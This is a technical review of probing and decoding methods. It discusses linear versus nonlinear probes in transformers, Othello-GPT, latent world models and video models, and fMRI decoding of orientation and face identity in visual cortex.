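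In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) try to explain the success of linear probes by the architecture of transformers. A transformer selects its next word with a linear readout, which scores each word in the vocabulary by a weighted sum of the final activations. Its attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in the text, also applies linear maps. Suppose such a readout extracts a feature, for example that the text is about France. Changes in the activations affect the readout only if they change the weighted sum. The information it extracts about France must therefore lie along one fixed direction, or one fixed set of directions if there are several sums, in every sentence where the feature occurs.

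To test the idea, they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic with 97 possible answers, and replaced its linear readout with a small nonlinear network. The model solved about 95% of held-out problems, but a linear probe on the same activations solved only about 20%. The linear probe did succeed in some training runs, where the model still arranged the numbers in a circle.

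The experiment is good evidence that a network can rely on information that a linear probe mostly misses. It is weaker evidence for the theory, because a linear readout is itself a linear decoder, so any model that answers correctly through one must have linearly decodable answers in its last layer. Similarly, the theorem applies only to features that a linear readout can recover. It describes the form these features take but doesn't establish which features have it. A feature that only the nonlinear blocks use could have a different form.

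Lee and colleagues note in their survey that most earlier theoretical results concern the last layer, although experiments tend to find the clearest linear codes in the middle layers. This mismatch is a further difficulty for theories of this kind, and nobody has fully explained it. They also object that the weak version of the hypothesis, which says only that some features are encoded linearly, is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a counterexample was not one of those features. They propose testing one claim at a time and specifying the model, layer, feature, data and largest error that still counts as success.

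### Black and white, or mine and theirs

The need to name the feature is clearest in experiments on the board game Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so one generally has to follow the game from the start to know a disc's colour.

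In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares played, such as A4, and learned to predict the next one. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

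Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error of 20.4% at the best layer of the trained network. The lowest error on an untrained network was 26.7%, so training seemed to have added little. Probes with one hidden layer reached an error of 1.7% on the trained network and 25.4% on the untrained one. They concluded that the network had a representation of the board, but not one with a simple linear form.

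The untrained network is an important comparison because the board follows entirely from the moves. Nanda notes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a powerful enough probe could extract the moves and compute the board itself. The probe with one hidden layer could not do that on the untrained network, so the network must have learned most of that computation during training.

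The linear probes that Li and colleagues trained were right 77% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, which is close to what a probe could achieve with no information about colour. About 53% of the squares are empty, and whether a square is empty depends only on whether someone has played there. A probe that identified every empty square and picked a colour at random for the rest would be right about 76% of the time (53% plus half of 47%).

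Nanda and colleagues used the same trained network but changed the target. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Linear probes then became slightly better than the nonlinear ones had been:

| Probe | Target | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common state of each square at that move) | Black, white or empty | 61.8% |
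| Linear | Black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer | Black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs or empty | 99.6% |

The reason is exclusive-or again. Let m be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc's colour is then m × t, with +1 for black and −1 for white. When m is +1, the disc is black on black's turns and white on white's turns. These two cases cancel when a linear probe is trained on all the moves, so the best weight for m is about zero.

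Nanda found that a linear probe trained only on one player's turns could tell black from white almost perfectly on those turns, and worked reasonably well on the other player's turns if its answers were reversed. He suspects that the earlier nonlinear probe had read off "mine" and the player's colour and computed their exclusive-or. Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted something like this, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both papers, had expected a truly nonlinear code.

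The network had little need to store discs as black or white, because it predicts moves for both players, and the legal moves stay the same if every disc changes colour along with the player to move. The first linear probes therefore failed because of the variable the experimenters had chosen. Given whose turn it is, "black" and "mine" carry the same information, but only "mine" was linear in the activations. Both groups also altered the activations to represent a different board and found that the network's predicted moves changed to match, so the network was using the encoded board state to predict moves.

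Later work found the same linear code in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) tested networks with as few as one layer. The one-layer network predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and its probe scores were similar to those from the first layers of larger networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the experiment to seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found evidence that they learn the board.

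There may be no neutral way to choose which variable to decode. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a unit whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. The unit encodes distance nonlinearly but encodes squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law, linearly.

The same problem can arise in the motor cortex. If some neurons follow a finger's speed regardless of direction, a linear decoder can't use them to estimate velocity, because their activity is the same whether the finger is bending or straightening. The Kalman filter used to compare posture with velocity during grasping is linear, so it could have missed velocity information encoded this way.

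### Control tasks

A nonlinear probe's success is ambiguous because the probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed to measure this by training the same probe on a meaningless task. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and probes that labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. "Run" might always be an adjective and "green" always a preposition. No rule of grammar connects these labels, so the probe can only memorise them word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

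selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe did no better than the linear one on the real task, but it could memorise almost any labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Using a linear probe does not prevent memorisation either, since the linear probe still learned 71% of the random labels.

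Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because words are easier to identify from the first layer. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can score well by memorising the usual part of speech for each word.

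*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the activations can contain information about random labels. If a layer identifies the word, it also determines the word's random label, so a good control score may partly reflect the layer. The paper tested a method that gets its answers by prompting the language model, which scored 74.5% on a control task, less than 20 points below its score on the real task. Selectivity would rank this method worst of those compared, but the paper's other tests supported the opposite conclusion.

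High selectivity only makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for a decoder's performance. Barez and colleagues go further, writing that it indicates the representation genuinely encodes the property. But a decoder that predicts reach direction from neurons that drive muscles would also be selective, because random labels for the reaches would be much harder to learn than the true directions.

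A control task can address a confound of this kind if researchers design it to do so. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) took internal states from language models as they reasoned step by step, and inserted them into runs without that reasoning. Probes predicted which states would lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe might have detected only how early a state was. The paper therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, so position alone cannot explain their success. The average margin was 0.284 with LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 with Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

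### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) include the effort a probe needs in its score. They imagine a sender who has the activations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible and can use a probe to compress them. A label that the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a label at 50% takes 1 bit and one at 90% takes about 0.15 bits. The receiver also needs the probe, so the total must include the bits needed to transmit it.

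One way to include it is to send the labels in blocks. The sender transmits a small first block without a probe. Both sides then train identical probes on that block, the sender uses the probe to compress the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. If the first block has n labels in K categories, the total is

description length = n log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation, probe trained on earlier blocks)

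A probe that learns the task from a few examples gives short codes early on and so a small total. The other method charges directly for the probe's weights:

description length = cost of the weights − Σ log₂ p(label | activation)

Here the code length of the weights is the number of bits needed to specify them, given a distribution that the sender and receiver agreed on beforehand. In practice, Voita and Titov average both terms over a range of possible weights, because weights that need little precision take fewer bits to send.

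Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo's input layer, which represents each word without its context. The probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so selectivity would have been negative. But the real labels took 163 kilobits to describe and the random ones 267, or 173 and 302 with the block method. When they tried ten different probes on this layer, eight were more accurate on the random labels, but all ten gave a shorter description length for the real ones.

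The second method also shows what the extra bits were used for, because it removes units that the probe does not need. Across the three layers, the probes for real labels kept between 33 and 75 units in each of their hidden layers, and the probes for random labels kept between 137 and 481.

Description length still depends on the amount of data. A fixed set of weights takes the same number of bits to send however many labels the sender transmits, so its share of the total shrinks as the data grow. With enough examples, even the network that computes exclusive-or would add almost no bits per label. The measure is therefore better suited to comparisons on the same data than to general claims about how much a layer encodes.

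### Usable information and the strongest probe

Xu and colleagues build the limit on the decoder into the definition of information. Let V be a family of decoders, such as all linear ones. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average cost in bits, −log₂ p, that any decoder in the family can reach when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y) the lowest it can reach without X. Then

usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

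If V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information. In the exclusive-or example, linear decoders can use 0 bits of information from a and b, while networks with two hidden units can use 1 bit. Adding unit c raises the amount linear decoders can use to 1 bit. This increase is consistent with the data-processing inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any.

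The definition helps explain why a probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is absent. Engineers sometimes train a network to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, by penalising it whenever a second network can predict the attribute from the first network's activations. On three standard datasets, Xu and colleagues found that this stopped the type of network used in training from predicting the attribute, but that other types could still predict it.

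Xu and colleagues show that, for linear decoders with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information equals R² multiplied by the target's variance. Usable information does not solve the problem of comparing posture with velocity, because it would be in degrees² for posture and (degrees/second)² for velocity, and changing the unit of time would change the ratio between them.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea of limiting the probe. They take the purpose of probing to be to estimate mutual information, which does not depend on any decoder. A probe's average cost in bits can never be lower than the true uncertainty H(Y | X), so every probe gives a lower bound:

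I(X; Y) ≥ H(Y) − average cost of the probe's predictions

The best-performing probe, however complex, gives the highest bound and so the best estimate. On this view, a probe that finds linguistic structure is no different from one that learns the task, because both show that the activations determine the answer.

The argument is correct about mutual information. Its weakness is that mutual information rarely answers the question that researchers are asking. A layer that preserves the sentence contains everything the sentence does about its grammar, whether or not the network has had any training. Pimentel and colleagues therefore compare a layer with a simplified version of itself. According to Belinkov, they apply a "control function" c to the activations h and measure how much information about the property z is lost:

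gain = I(z; h) − I(z; c(h))

If c keeps only the identity of the word, the gain measures what the context adds. This resembles selectivity, which also discounts what a probe can learn from the word alone. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) showed that the two criteria have the same errors apart from terms they consider irrelevant, and that the criteria select much the same probes in practice.

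Much of the disagreement therefore comes from asking different questions. A strong probe suits testing whether information has survived to a given layer, for example when checking that a network has discarded private data. A limited probe is better for testing whether the next layer could read the information easily. Belinkov describes a later proposal, also by Pimentel and colleagues, to report accuracy for a range of probes from simple to complex. For Othello, accuracy would rise steeply with probe complexity for the labels "black" and "white", and almost not at all for "mine" and "theirs".

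## Position and velocity in networks trained on moving scenes

Artificial networks trained in a simulator allow a cleaner test than the cortex does. Researchers can record every unit, they know the position and velocity of every object exactly, and they can retrain the network on inputs that lack velocity. If a probe then fails to recover velocity, they can check whether the information was present.

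### Latent world models

A latent world model has two learned parts. The encoder compresses each observation, such as a video frame, into a list of numbers called a latent code. The transition rule takes the current code and an action, such as a push to the left, and predicts the next code. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a forecast, called a rollout, without producing any images.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduced a small network trained on moving scenes. Its encoder turns a single frame into a code of 192 numbers, and its transition rule predicts the next frame's code using the codes of up to three recent frames. Training reduces the squared distance between the predicted code and the actual code of the next frame. The encoder could make that distance zero by giving every frame the same code, so a second term in the training loss keeps the codes spread out.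 To plan, the software tries many sequences of actions and picks the one whose predicted final code is closest to the code of a goal image.

### Removing velocity from the input

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested LeWorldModel and two models that also learn from rewards, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. The three simulated tasks were swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole hinged to a moving cart (CartPole), and bringing the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target. They trained some networks on rendered images and others on the simulator's true state. They then froze each network and trained a separate probe with two hidden layers for each state variable.

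Each probe's score is its error on held-out episodes as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled targets. Perfect decoding scores 0%, and a probe without useful information scores around 100%. Scores were mostly between 0% and 7% for position and between 3% and 22% for velocity. The networks trained on images had much larger velocity errors than those trained on true states.

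The gap between position and velocity is hard to interpret by itself because the two percentages have different denominators, as do the scores for posture and velocity in the cortex. A stronger test keeps velocity as the target and changes the input. On CartPole, the velocity error with three frames was 11% for TD-MPC2 and 10% for LeWorldModel. With one frame, it rose to about 130% for both. When the researchers also fed the true velocities into the encoder, the error fell to between 1% and 2% with either one frame or three.

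Here poor decoding did track missing information. The low score alone would not have established this, since the probe might have been too weak. But the same kind of probe succeeded once velocity was in the input, and there is an independent reason why it had to fail with one frame. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, spell this reason out. Without motion blur, a pole swinging left and a pole swinging right through the same angle produce identical pixels. The encoder must therefore give both the same code, however large it is and however long it trains. (A single frame can still help if position happens to predict velocity in the data.)

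An error of 10% with three frames is more ambiguous. Successive frames show how far the pole has moved, so the input contains velocity, at least to the precision of the pixels. The encoder may have discarded some of it or kept it in a form the probe could not fully read. DreamerV3 is an exception to the pattern, because supplying velocity reduced its error only from 9.5% to 8.1%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the supplied velocity reached the part of the model that processes new observations but not the part that predicts without them.

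Zhang and colleagues also ran linear probes on the released LeWorldModel networks for four tasks. The probes predicted position with an R² of 0.94 to 0.98, but the R² for velocity was about zero, even when the probe received the codes of three frames. An early version of the test gave a velocity R² of 0.86, but only because a random split put neighbouring frames in both the training and test data.

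The argument about identical pixels explains the zero for one frame but not the zero for three, which measurement error could partly explain. Suppose position has a variance of 1 and the probe recovers it with an R² of 0.95, so each estimate has an error variance of 0.05. If an object typically moves a twentieth of position's standard deviation between frames, the movement has a variance of 0.0025. Subtracting two estimates with independent errors gives an error variance of 0.1, so the R² for velocity is only about 0.02.

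The fitted probes may also have missed available information about velocity. In two of the seven comparisons, the objects' true positions alone predicted velocity with an R² of about 0.08, while the probes scored slightly below zero. The codes contained position in linear form, so if the baseline was also linear, a linear probe should have been able to get close to 0.08.

The training task also matters. In PushT, where an agent pushes a block across a table, the simulator's damping setting makes objects lose their speed at every step, so a network trained on these scenes gains little from tracking velocity. On CartPole, where the pole keeps swinging, a nonlinear probe recovered velocity from LeWorldModel's codes for three frames. The two results differ in both task and probe, so they don't show which made the difference.

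### Accurate decoding with inaccurate dynamics

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions. Different states must have different codes, and predicting the next code must give the same result as letting the real system move and encoding what follows. Probes give evidence only about the first condition. To test the second, they compare the codes in a rollout with the codes of the frames that actually occurred, and report an R² that they call latent rollout consistency.

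They built counterexamples from CartPole's own simulator, without a trained world model. In one, the code is the true state, so every probe has an R² of 1, but they add noise to the transition rule, which makes the forecasts go wrong and the planner earn less reward. In another, they scramble the state with an invertible nonlinear function. A linear probe does poorly even before they add noise, although no information is lost and a nonlinear probe still reaches an R² of 1.

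Rollout consistency can also mislead. With exact transitions and noise added to the encoder, consistency collapsed even though decoder performance stayed high and reward could stay high.

Another experiment trained real networks on scrambled states. The five numbers that describe CartPole passed through up to three reversible layers before reaching the encoder, so the input always contained the full state. With one layer, LeWorldModel's position error was about 0.5% and the planner solved the task. With two, the error rose above 1.5% and the planner failed. Worse decoding therefore does not imply that the input lacks information, so a high error alone could not support the one-frame result. The scrambling experiment also does not show whether the encoder discarded part of the state or stored it in a form that the nonlinear probe could not read.

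### Better velocity decoding without much more reward

If velocity was what the image-trained networks lacked, supplying it should have improved their control of the cart. For LeWorldModel on CartPole, it made the forecasts better but left most of the gap in reward:

| Input | Velocity error | Rollout consistency after 10 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 0.7% | 100% | 757 |
| Three frames | 10.2% | 96.7% | 151 |
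| Three frames and velocity | 1.3% | 99.6% | 178 |
| One frame | 130.4% | 79.4% | 171 |
| One frame and velocity | 1.3% | 99.3% | 195 |

Velocity could not be decoded at all from the network given one frame, but that network earned slightly more reward than the one given three. Adding velocity to TD-MPC2's three frames also changed its reward little, although its rollout consistency rose from 30% to 81%.

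The explanation differs between the two models. TD-MPC2 learns a controller together with its world model, and the controller may make up for poor forecasts. LeWorldModel has no such controller, but Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that swinging up the pole takes longer than the 30 steps over which they measured the improvement in its forecasts.

Velocity may matter more in tasks that require it. Zhang and colleagues built a network that computes a separate motion code from the differences between successive frames, and tested how well it could stop at a goal. The network finished 55% closer to the goal on a pendulum task and 64% closer on a cart-and-pole task than a comparable network without the motion code. They had to design the task carefully because in an earlier version a planner without velocity could succeed by making oversized corrections.

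How the code is arranged can also matter more for planning than what a probe can recover from it. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on scenes with one ball that moved by itself and one that the planner controlled. The distance between two codes correlated at 0.40 with the change in the free ball's position and at about zero with the change in the controlled ball's. The planner reached its goal in 1.1% of trials. Adding a training signal about the balls' positions raised this to 92.4%.

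Distances between codes cannot establish Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that the encoder did not preserve the controlled ball's position. Suppose one number in the code is 100 times the free ball's position and another is the controlled ball's position. The free ball's position then determines nearly all of the distance between codes, yet a linear probe can recover both positions perfectly. A planner that minimises this distance would still do badly, because the controlled ball's position barely affects the distance. However, planning can succeed even when the correlation is low. On the two-jointed arm, the correlation was 0.01 and the planner succeeded 85% of the time.

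### Speed before direction

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed larger networks trained on ordinary video. These included V-JEPA 2, which learns to predict the codes of hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAE-v2, which learns to fill in the missing pixels. The test videos showed a ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. At each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over all patches of the video and fitted linear probes to the averages.

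Speed was decodable from the earliest layers, but direction and the horizontal and vertical components of velocity became reliably decodable only about a third of the way through the network. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the networks represent motion in polar coordinates (speed and direction) rather than Cartesian ones (horizontal and vertical velocity).

The early-layer results support a separate speed signal. If those layers had carried only the two Cartesian components in linear form, a linear probe could not have read speed from them, because balls moving in opposite directions would cancel out. The late arrival of the Cartesian components is less informative, because their scores have to rise when direction becomes decodable. Suppose that a layer carried direction perfectly and nothing about speed. The best estimate of horizontal velocity would then be the average speed, 4 m/s,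 times the cosine of the direction. The mean squared speed is 20, so this estimate has an R² of 4² ÷ 20, or 0.8. A layer that carried only speed would give an R² of zero. At later layers, where all of these quantities are decodable, the profile does not favour either description.

Later layers cannot add information about direction, so the network must already have it before decoder performance rises. In an appendix, Joseph and colleagues report that early layers carry signals about direction, but these are tied to particular places in the frame. In the 24-layer version of V-JEPA 2, direction became decodable from individual patches between layers 7 and 8. At about the same depth, probes trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other half. The late rise in performance therefore shows where the network puts the information into a form that is the same across the frame.

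Averaging may preserve information about speed better than information about position. Each input patch covers two successive frames, so even the first layer can respond to change, and a fast ball changes more patches than a slow one.

Acceleration was also decodable early, and Joseph and colleagues infer that the networks do not derive it from velocity. Their videos cannot establish this, because every accelerating ball started from rest and moved under a constant force for the same two-thirds of a second. Its average speed in m/s was therefore always a third of its acceleration in m/s², so a probe could decode the size of the acceleration perfectly from average speed alone.

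Direction also seems to occupy many dimensions. The researchers trained a probe to decode direction, removed the part of the activations that it used, trained another probe on what was left, and continued until decoding failed. A third of the way through the network, they had to remove roughly 40 to 50 dimensions. This method can overcount. In the earlier example of two neurons with shared noise, the best probe uses A − B. Removing that difference leaves A + B, which still contains the signal, so a second probe succeeds even though there is only one signal.

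They also edited the activations to make every ball appear to move in one chosen direction, then read the result with a probe trained on other videos. Before the edit, this probe's readings were on average 83° from the chosen direction. Editing along one to five of the earlier probes left the error above 50°, and editing along 20 reduced it to 12°. The large count is therefore less likely to be only an artefact of the removal method. However, the test measured only another probe's output, not what the network did with the edited activations.

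Probes for whether a video was physically possible began to succeed at the same depth as probes for direction of motion. The two sets of probes used directions in activation space that overlapped no more than random ones would. The network could still reuse direction of motion when it detects an impossible event, although Joseph and colleagues take the low overlap to rule this out. A ball that suddenly reverses is impossible because its direction of motion changes, and a nonlinear comparison of that direction at two moments can depend on it without sharing its linear code.

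Blocking attention between nearby patches and moments in these layers gives better evidence of shared processing. It reduced the R² for direction from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on possible and impossible videos from 78% to 62%, but hardly changed accuracy at classifying still photographs. The two abilities therefore depend on some of the same processing, even if their probes read different parts of the activations.

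### When linear and nonlinear probes disagree

Gao and Xu (2026), in *Fast LeWorldModel*, modified LeWorldModel to predict several future codes at once, and compared both versions on PushT. The table gives the R² for the angle of the block, calculated from their reported errors:

| Model | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Fast LeWorldModel | 0.69 | 0.99 |

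A linear probe recovers the angle more accurately from the original model, while a nonlinear probe does better on the new version. Both results can be right, because the new version may encode the angle slightly more precisely but in a less linear form. Neither result predicts how well the models plan, since both models succeeded on 96% of PushT trials.

The disagreement is larger in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026). One of its tests uses pairs of nearly identical videos, one physically plausible and one not, and counts a pair as correct only if the probe classifies both videos correctly. A linear probe and a nonlinear probe received the same averaged activations. A third, "attentive" probe received the activations of every patch and could compare them across time.

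| Model | Linear | Nonlinear | Attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 47.5% | 87.7% | 95.0% |
| VideoMAE | 35.8% | 64.7% | 91.9% |
| LTX-Video | 50.2% | 68.6% | 83.0% |

Of the six models tested, LTX-Video, which generates videos, scored highest with a linear probe and lowest with an attentive probe. The linear and nonlinear probes received the same input, so the gain from linear to nonlinear must come from the form of the probe. The attentive probe received richer input, which could also contribute to its further gain.

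Controls make it unlikely that the attentive probe learned the task on its own. When Punzo and colleagues retrained it on V-JEPA with shuffled labels, its score fell to 10%. When they replaced each test video with a single repeated frame from it, the score fell to about 11%. Both figures are below the 25% that independent guesses would give, because a probe that can't tell the two videos apart tends to give both the same answer and so gets one wrong. Putting the frames in random order lowered the score only to 72%. Much of the score therefore did not depend on the order of events.

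In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue for linear probes. They studied networks that predict physical simulations, including a supernova that the networks predicted poorly. A linear probe's estimates of total internal energy had a correlation of only 0.21 with the true values. When they retrained the entire network to predict energy, the correlation rose to 0.71, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the original network had learned the physics.

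That is a good reason not to judge a network by what it can do after retraining, but it is a weaker argument against nonlinear probes, which don't change the network. In another of their experiments, a network predicted the orbits of planets. A nonlinear probe recovered the force on a planet from early layers better than a linear probe did, though the linear probe had caught up by the ninth block. Linear probes alone would not have shown that the early layers already contained much of this information.

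Their baseline also shows that a linear probe can fail to recover a quantity that is linear in its inputs. In a simulation of turbulent gas, the internal energy is 1.5 times the pressure summed over the grid. Pressure was one of the inputs, so a weighted sum of the inputs gives the current energy exactly, and the target was the energy only one time step later. Yet the linear probe that Internò and colleagues fitted to the raw inputs reached a correlation of 0.32. It had a separate weight for every grid point, while their probe on the network's activations used the same weights everywhere. The difference between the two scores therefore partly reflects how hard each probe was to fit, and overstates what the network added.

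## When the recording or the data decides whether a decoder works

In a brain, unlike in an artificial network, the recording instrument can make a decoder succeed or fail for reasons that have little to do with what the neurons encode. There are well-studied examples of both outcomes in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity, averaged over small blocks of tissue called voxels. According to *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (2016), a typical voxel in V1, the primary visual cortex, contains about 40,000 neurons.

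Averaging over so many neurons can hide what they respond to. Suppose each neuron fires 20 times per second for one of two stimuli and 10 times for the other. If half the neurons prefer each stimulus, the voxel's total is the same for both. If the preferences are scattered at random, typically about 200 more neurons will prefer one stimulus than the other, and the totals will differ by 2,000 spikes per second out of 600,000, or 0.3%. But if the neurons sit in 100 clusters of 400 that share a preference, the typical difference rises to about 7%. What a decoder can recover from fMRI therefore depends on how neurons are arranged as well as what they respond to.

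### Stripes in the visual cortex

Many V1 neurons respond best to edges at a particular orientation, and neurons with similar preferences sit together in columns. In monkeys these columns are 0.3 to 0.5 mm wide, far too narrow for a 3 mm voxel to resolve, so it was a surprise when Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, decoded orientation from fMRI. Four people looked at the centre of a ring filled with stripes at one of eight orientations. For each 16-second presentation, the decoder computed a weighted sum of the responses of 400 voxels for each orientation and chose the orientation with the largest sum. Its typical error ranged from 18° to 31° across the four people, compared with 53° for guessing.

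In two people, a decoder trained on one day worked almost as well more than a month later. When the stripes in the left and right halves of the display had different orientations, activity on each side of the brain predicted the orientation on the opposite side of the display 96% of the time and on its own side only 55% of the time, close to chance. Eye movements would have affected both sides, so they can't explain the result.

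Kamitani and Tong attributed their decoder's success to the orientation columns. If the columns are slightly irregular, each voxel will contain a few more columns for one orientation than for another, and a decoder can combine many of these small biases. In their simulation, perfectly regular columns gave poor decoding and slightly irregular ones gave results much like the real data. Irregular columns could therefore explain the result, though the simulation doesn't establish that they do.

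They also tested a coarser explanation, that voxels respond more to radial stripes, which point towards the centre of gaze. They divided the visual field into 16 wedges and adjusted the data so that each wedge had the same average response on every trial. The error rose only from 22.7° to 26.7°, so they concluded that local variation provided most of the information.

Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011), in *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns*, reached the opposite conclusion. They presented stripes that rotated through 16 orientations every 24 seconds and, in separate scans, a pair of wedges that rotated around the centre. They used these scans to measure each voxel's preferred orientation and preferred position. The two preferences matched closely, forming a map of radial preferences that extended across V1. They report that this coarse map was necessary and sufficient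 for decoding orientation.

The map itself may come partly from the stimulus. Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018), in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, studied the edges of striped patterns. Cutting stripes off at a border adds components at other orientations and widths to the image there, and the angle between the stripes and the border determines which ones. Neurons near the border respond to both the stripes and these added components. Roth and colleagues ran the stimuli from the 2011 experiment through a model of V1 and summed the responses of all its orientation channels at each location. The sum should have had no preferred orientation, but it was larger for radial stripes.

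If the border causes the preference, a different border should change it. Roth and colleagues varied the contrast of the stripes either in rings around the centre or in spokes running outward from it. With rings, voxels responded most to radial stripes, and with spokes they responded most to stripes at right angles to those. A decoder trained and tested on the same kind of pattern was accurate. When it was trained on one kind and tested on the other, it scored below chance, but shifting the orientation labels by 90° made it almost as accurate as before. The decoder was therefore mostly using the way the stripes met the changes in contrast.

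Blurring the edge does not solve the problem, because any change in contrast has this effect. Kamitani and Tong's adjustment would not have removed the effect either. Even with the wedge's average held constant, voxels near the inner and outer edges of the ring would still have differed from those in the middle of the same wedge.

Other results suggest that neither coarse maps nor borders fully explain orientation decoding. *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps* (Alink, Krugliak and colleagues, 2013) reported decoding without a preference map that spans V1. In *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* (2017), Alink, Walther and colleagues found voxels with opposite preferences side by side in a small patch of V1, and could decode orientation from either set alone. A smooth map cannot easily produce this mixture, but borders might. Roth and colleagues point out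 that a study that found such a mixture used stimuli with extra edges, though they accept that their own data could contain other orientation signals. *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* (2022) still found a radial map after compensating for the effect of borders, so part of the coarse map probably reflects the neurons' own preferences.

Recordings from single neurons in cats and monkeys had established that V1 encodes orientation long before the decoding result, which was itself weak evidence for it. In the model, the signal could still be decoded after summing had removed the orientation preferences. Similar success in a less familiar area would therefore not show that its neurons are tuned to orientation, and it would show even less about how they are arranged.

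### Faces that imaging could not tell apart

The opposite error is to conclude that neurons lack information because imaging cannot recover it. Macaques have several small areas in the temporal lobe, called face patches, where most neurons respond more to faces than to other objects. Dubois (2013), in *Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI*, compared decoding from single-neuron recordings with decoding from fMRI, using the same 20 photographs of four men, each shown from five viewpoints. A linear decoder identified the men almost perfectly from the responses of 159 neurons in AM, the face patch nearest the front of the brain.

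Two other monkeys saw the photographs in a scanner. The conditions were better than in most human studies, with voxels 1 mm wide and an injected contrast agent that roughly triples the signal-to-noise ratio. A linear decoder recovered the viewpoint from all three patches tested, in both monkeys. In a patch called AL it confused left and right profiles, as the decoder of single neurons had. But it could not identify the men from AM. In one monkey it identified them with some success from the other patches, mainly because the photographs of one man were brighter than the rest.

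Dubois found that the clearest difference between viewpoint and identity was in how the neurons were arranged. In AL, neurons within a millimetre of each other tended to prefer the same viewpoint, but not the same identity. Noise was not the main reason identity decoding failed, because AM in one monkey had about as good a signal as patches in the other monkey where viewpoint decoding worked. Nor did fewer neurons respond to each identity than to each viewpoint. *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System* (Dubois, de Berker and Tsao, 2015), the published version of the study, concludes that fMRI decoding of identity failed because the neurons that encode identity are only weakly clustered.

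This explanation fits AL better than AM, where clustering was weak for both identity and viewpoint but only viewpoint could be decoded. The result does not mean that fMRI can never distinguish faces. *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* (2015) reports distinguishing them with fMRI in a face-selective area of the human brain.

### When a null result counts as evidence of absence

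Without the single-neuron recordings, someone could easily have concluded from the scans that AM does not encode identity. The viewpoint result would have made that conclusion more convincing. It served as a positive control, a test on a quantity the method should be able to detect, and showed that the scanner, photographs and decoder all worked.

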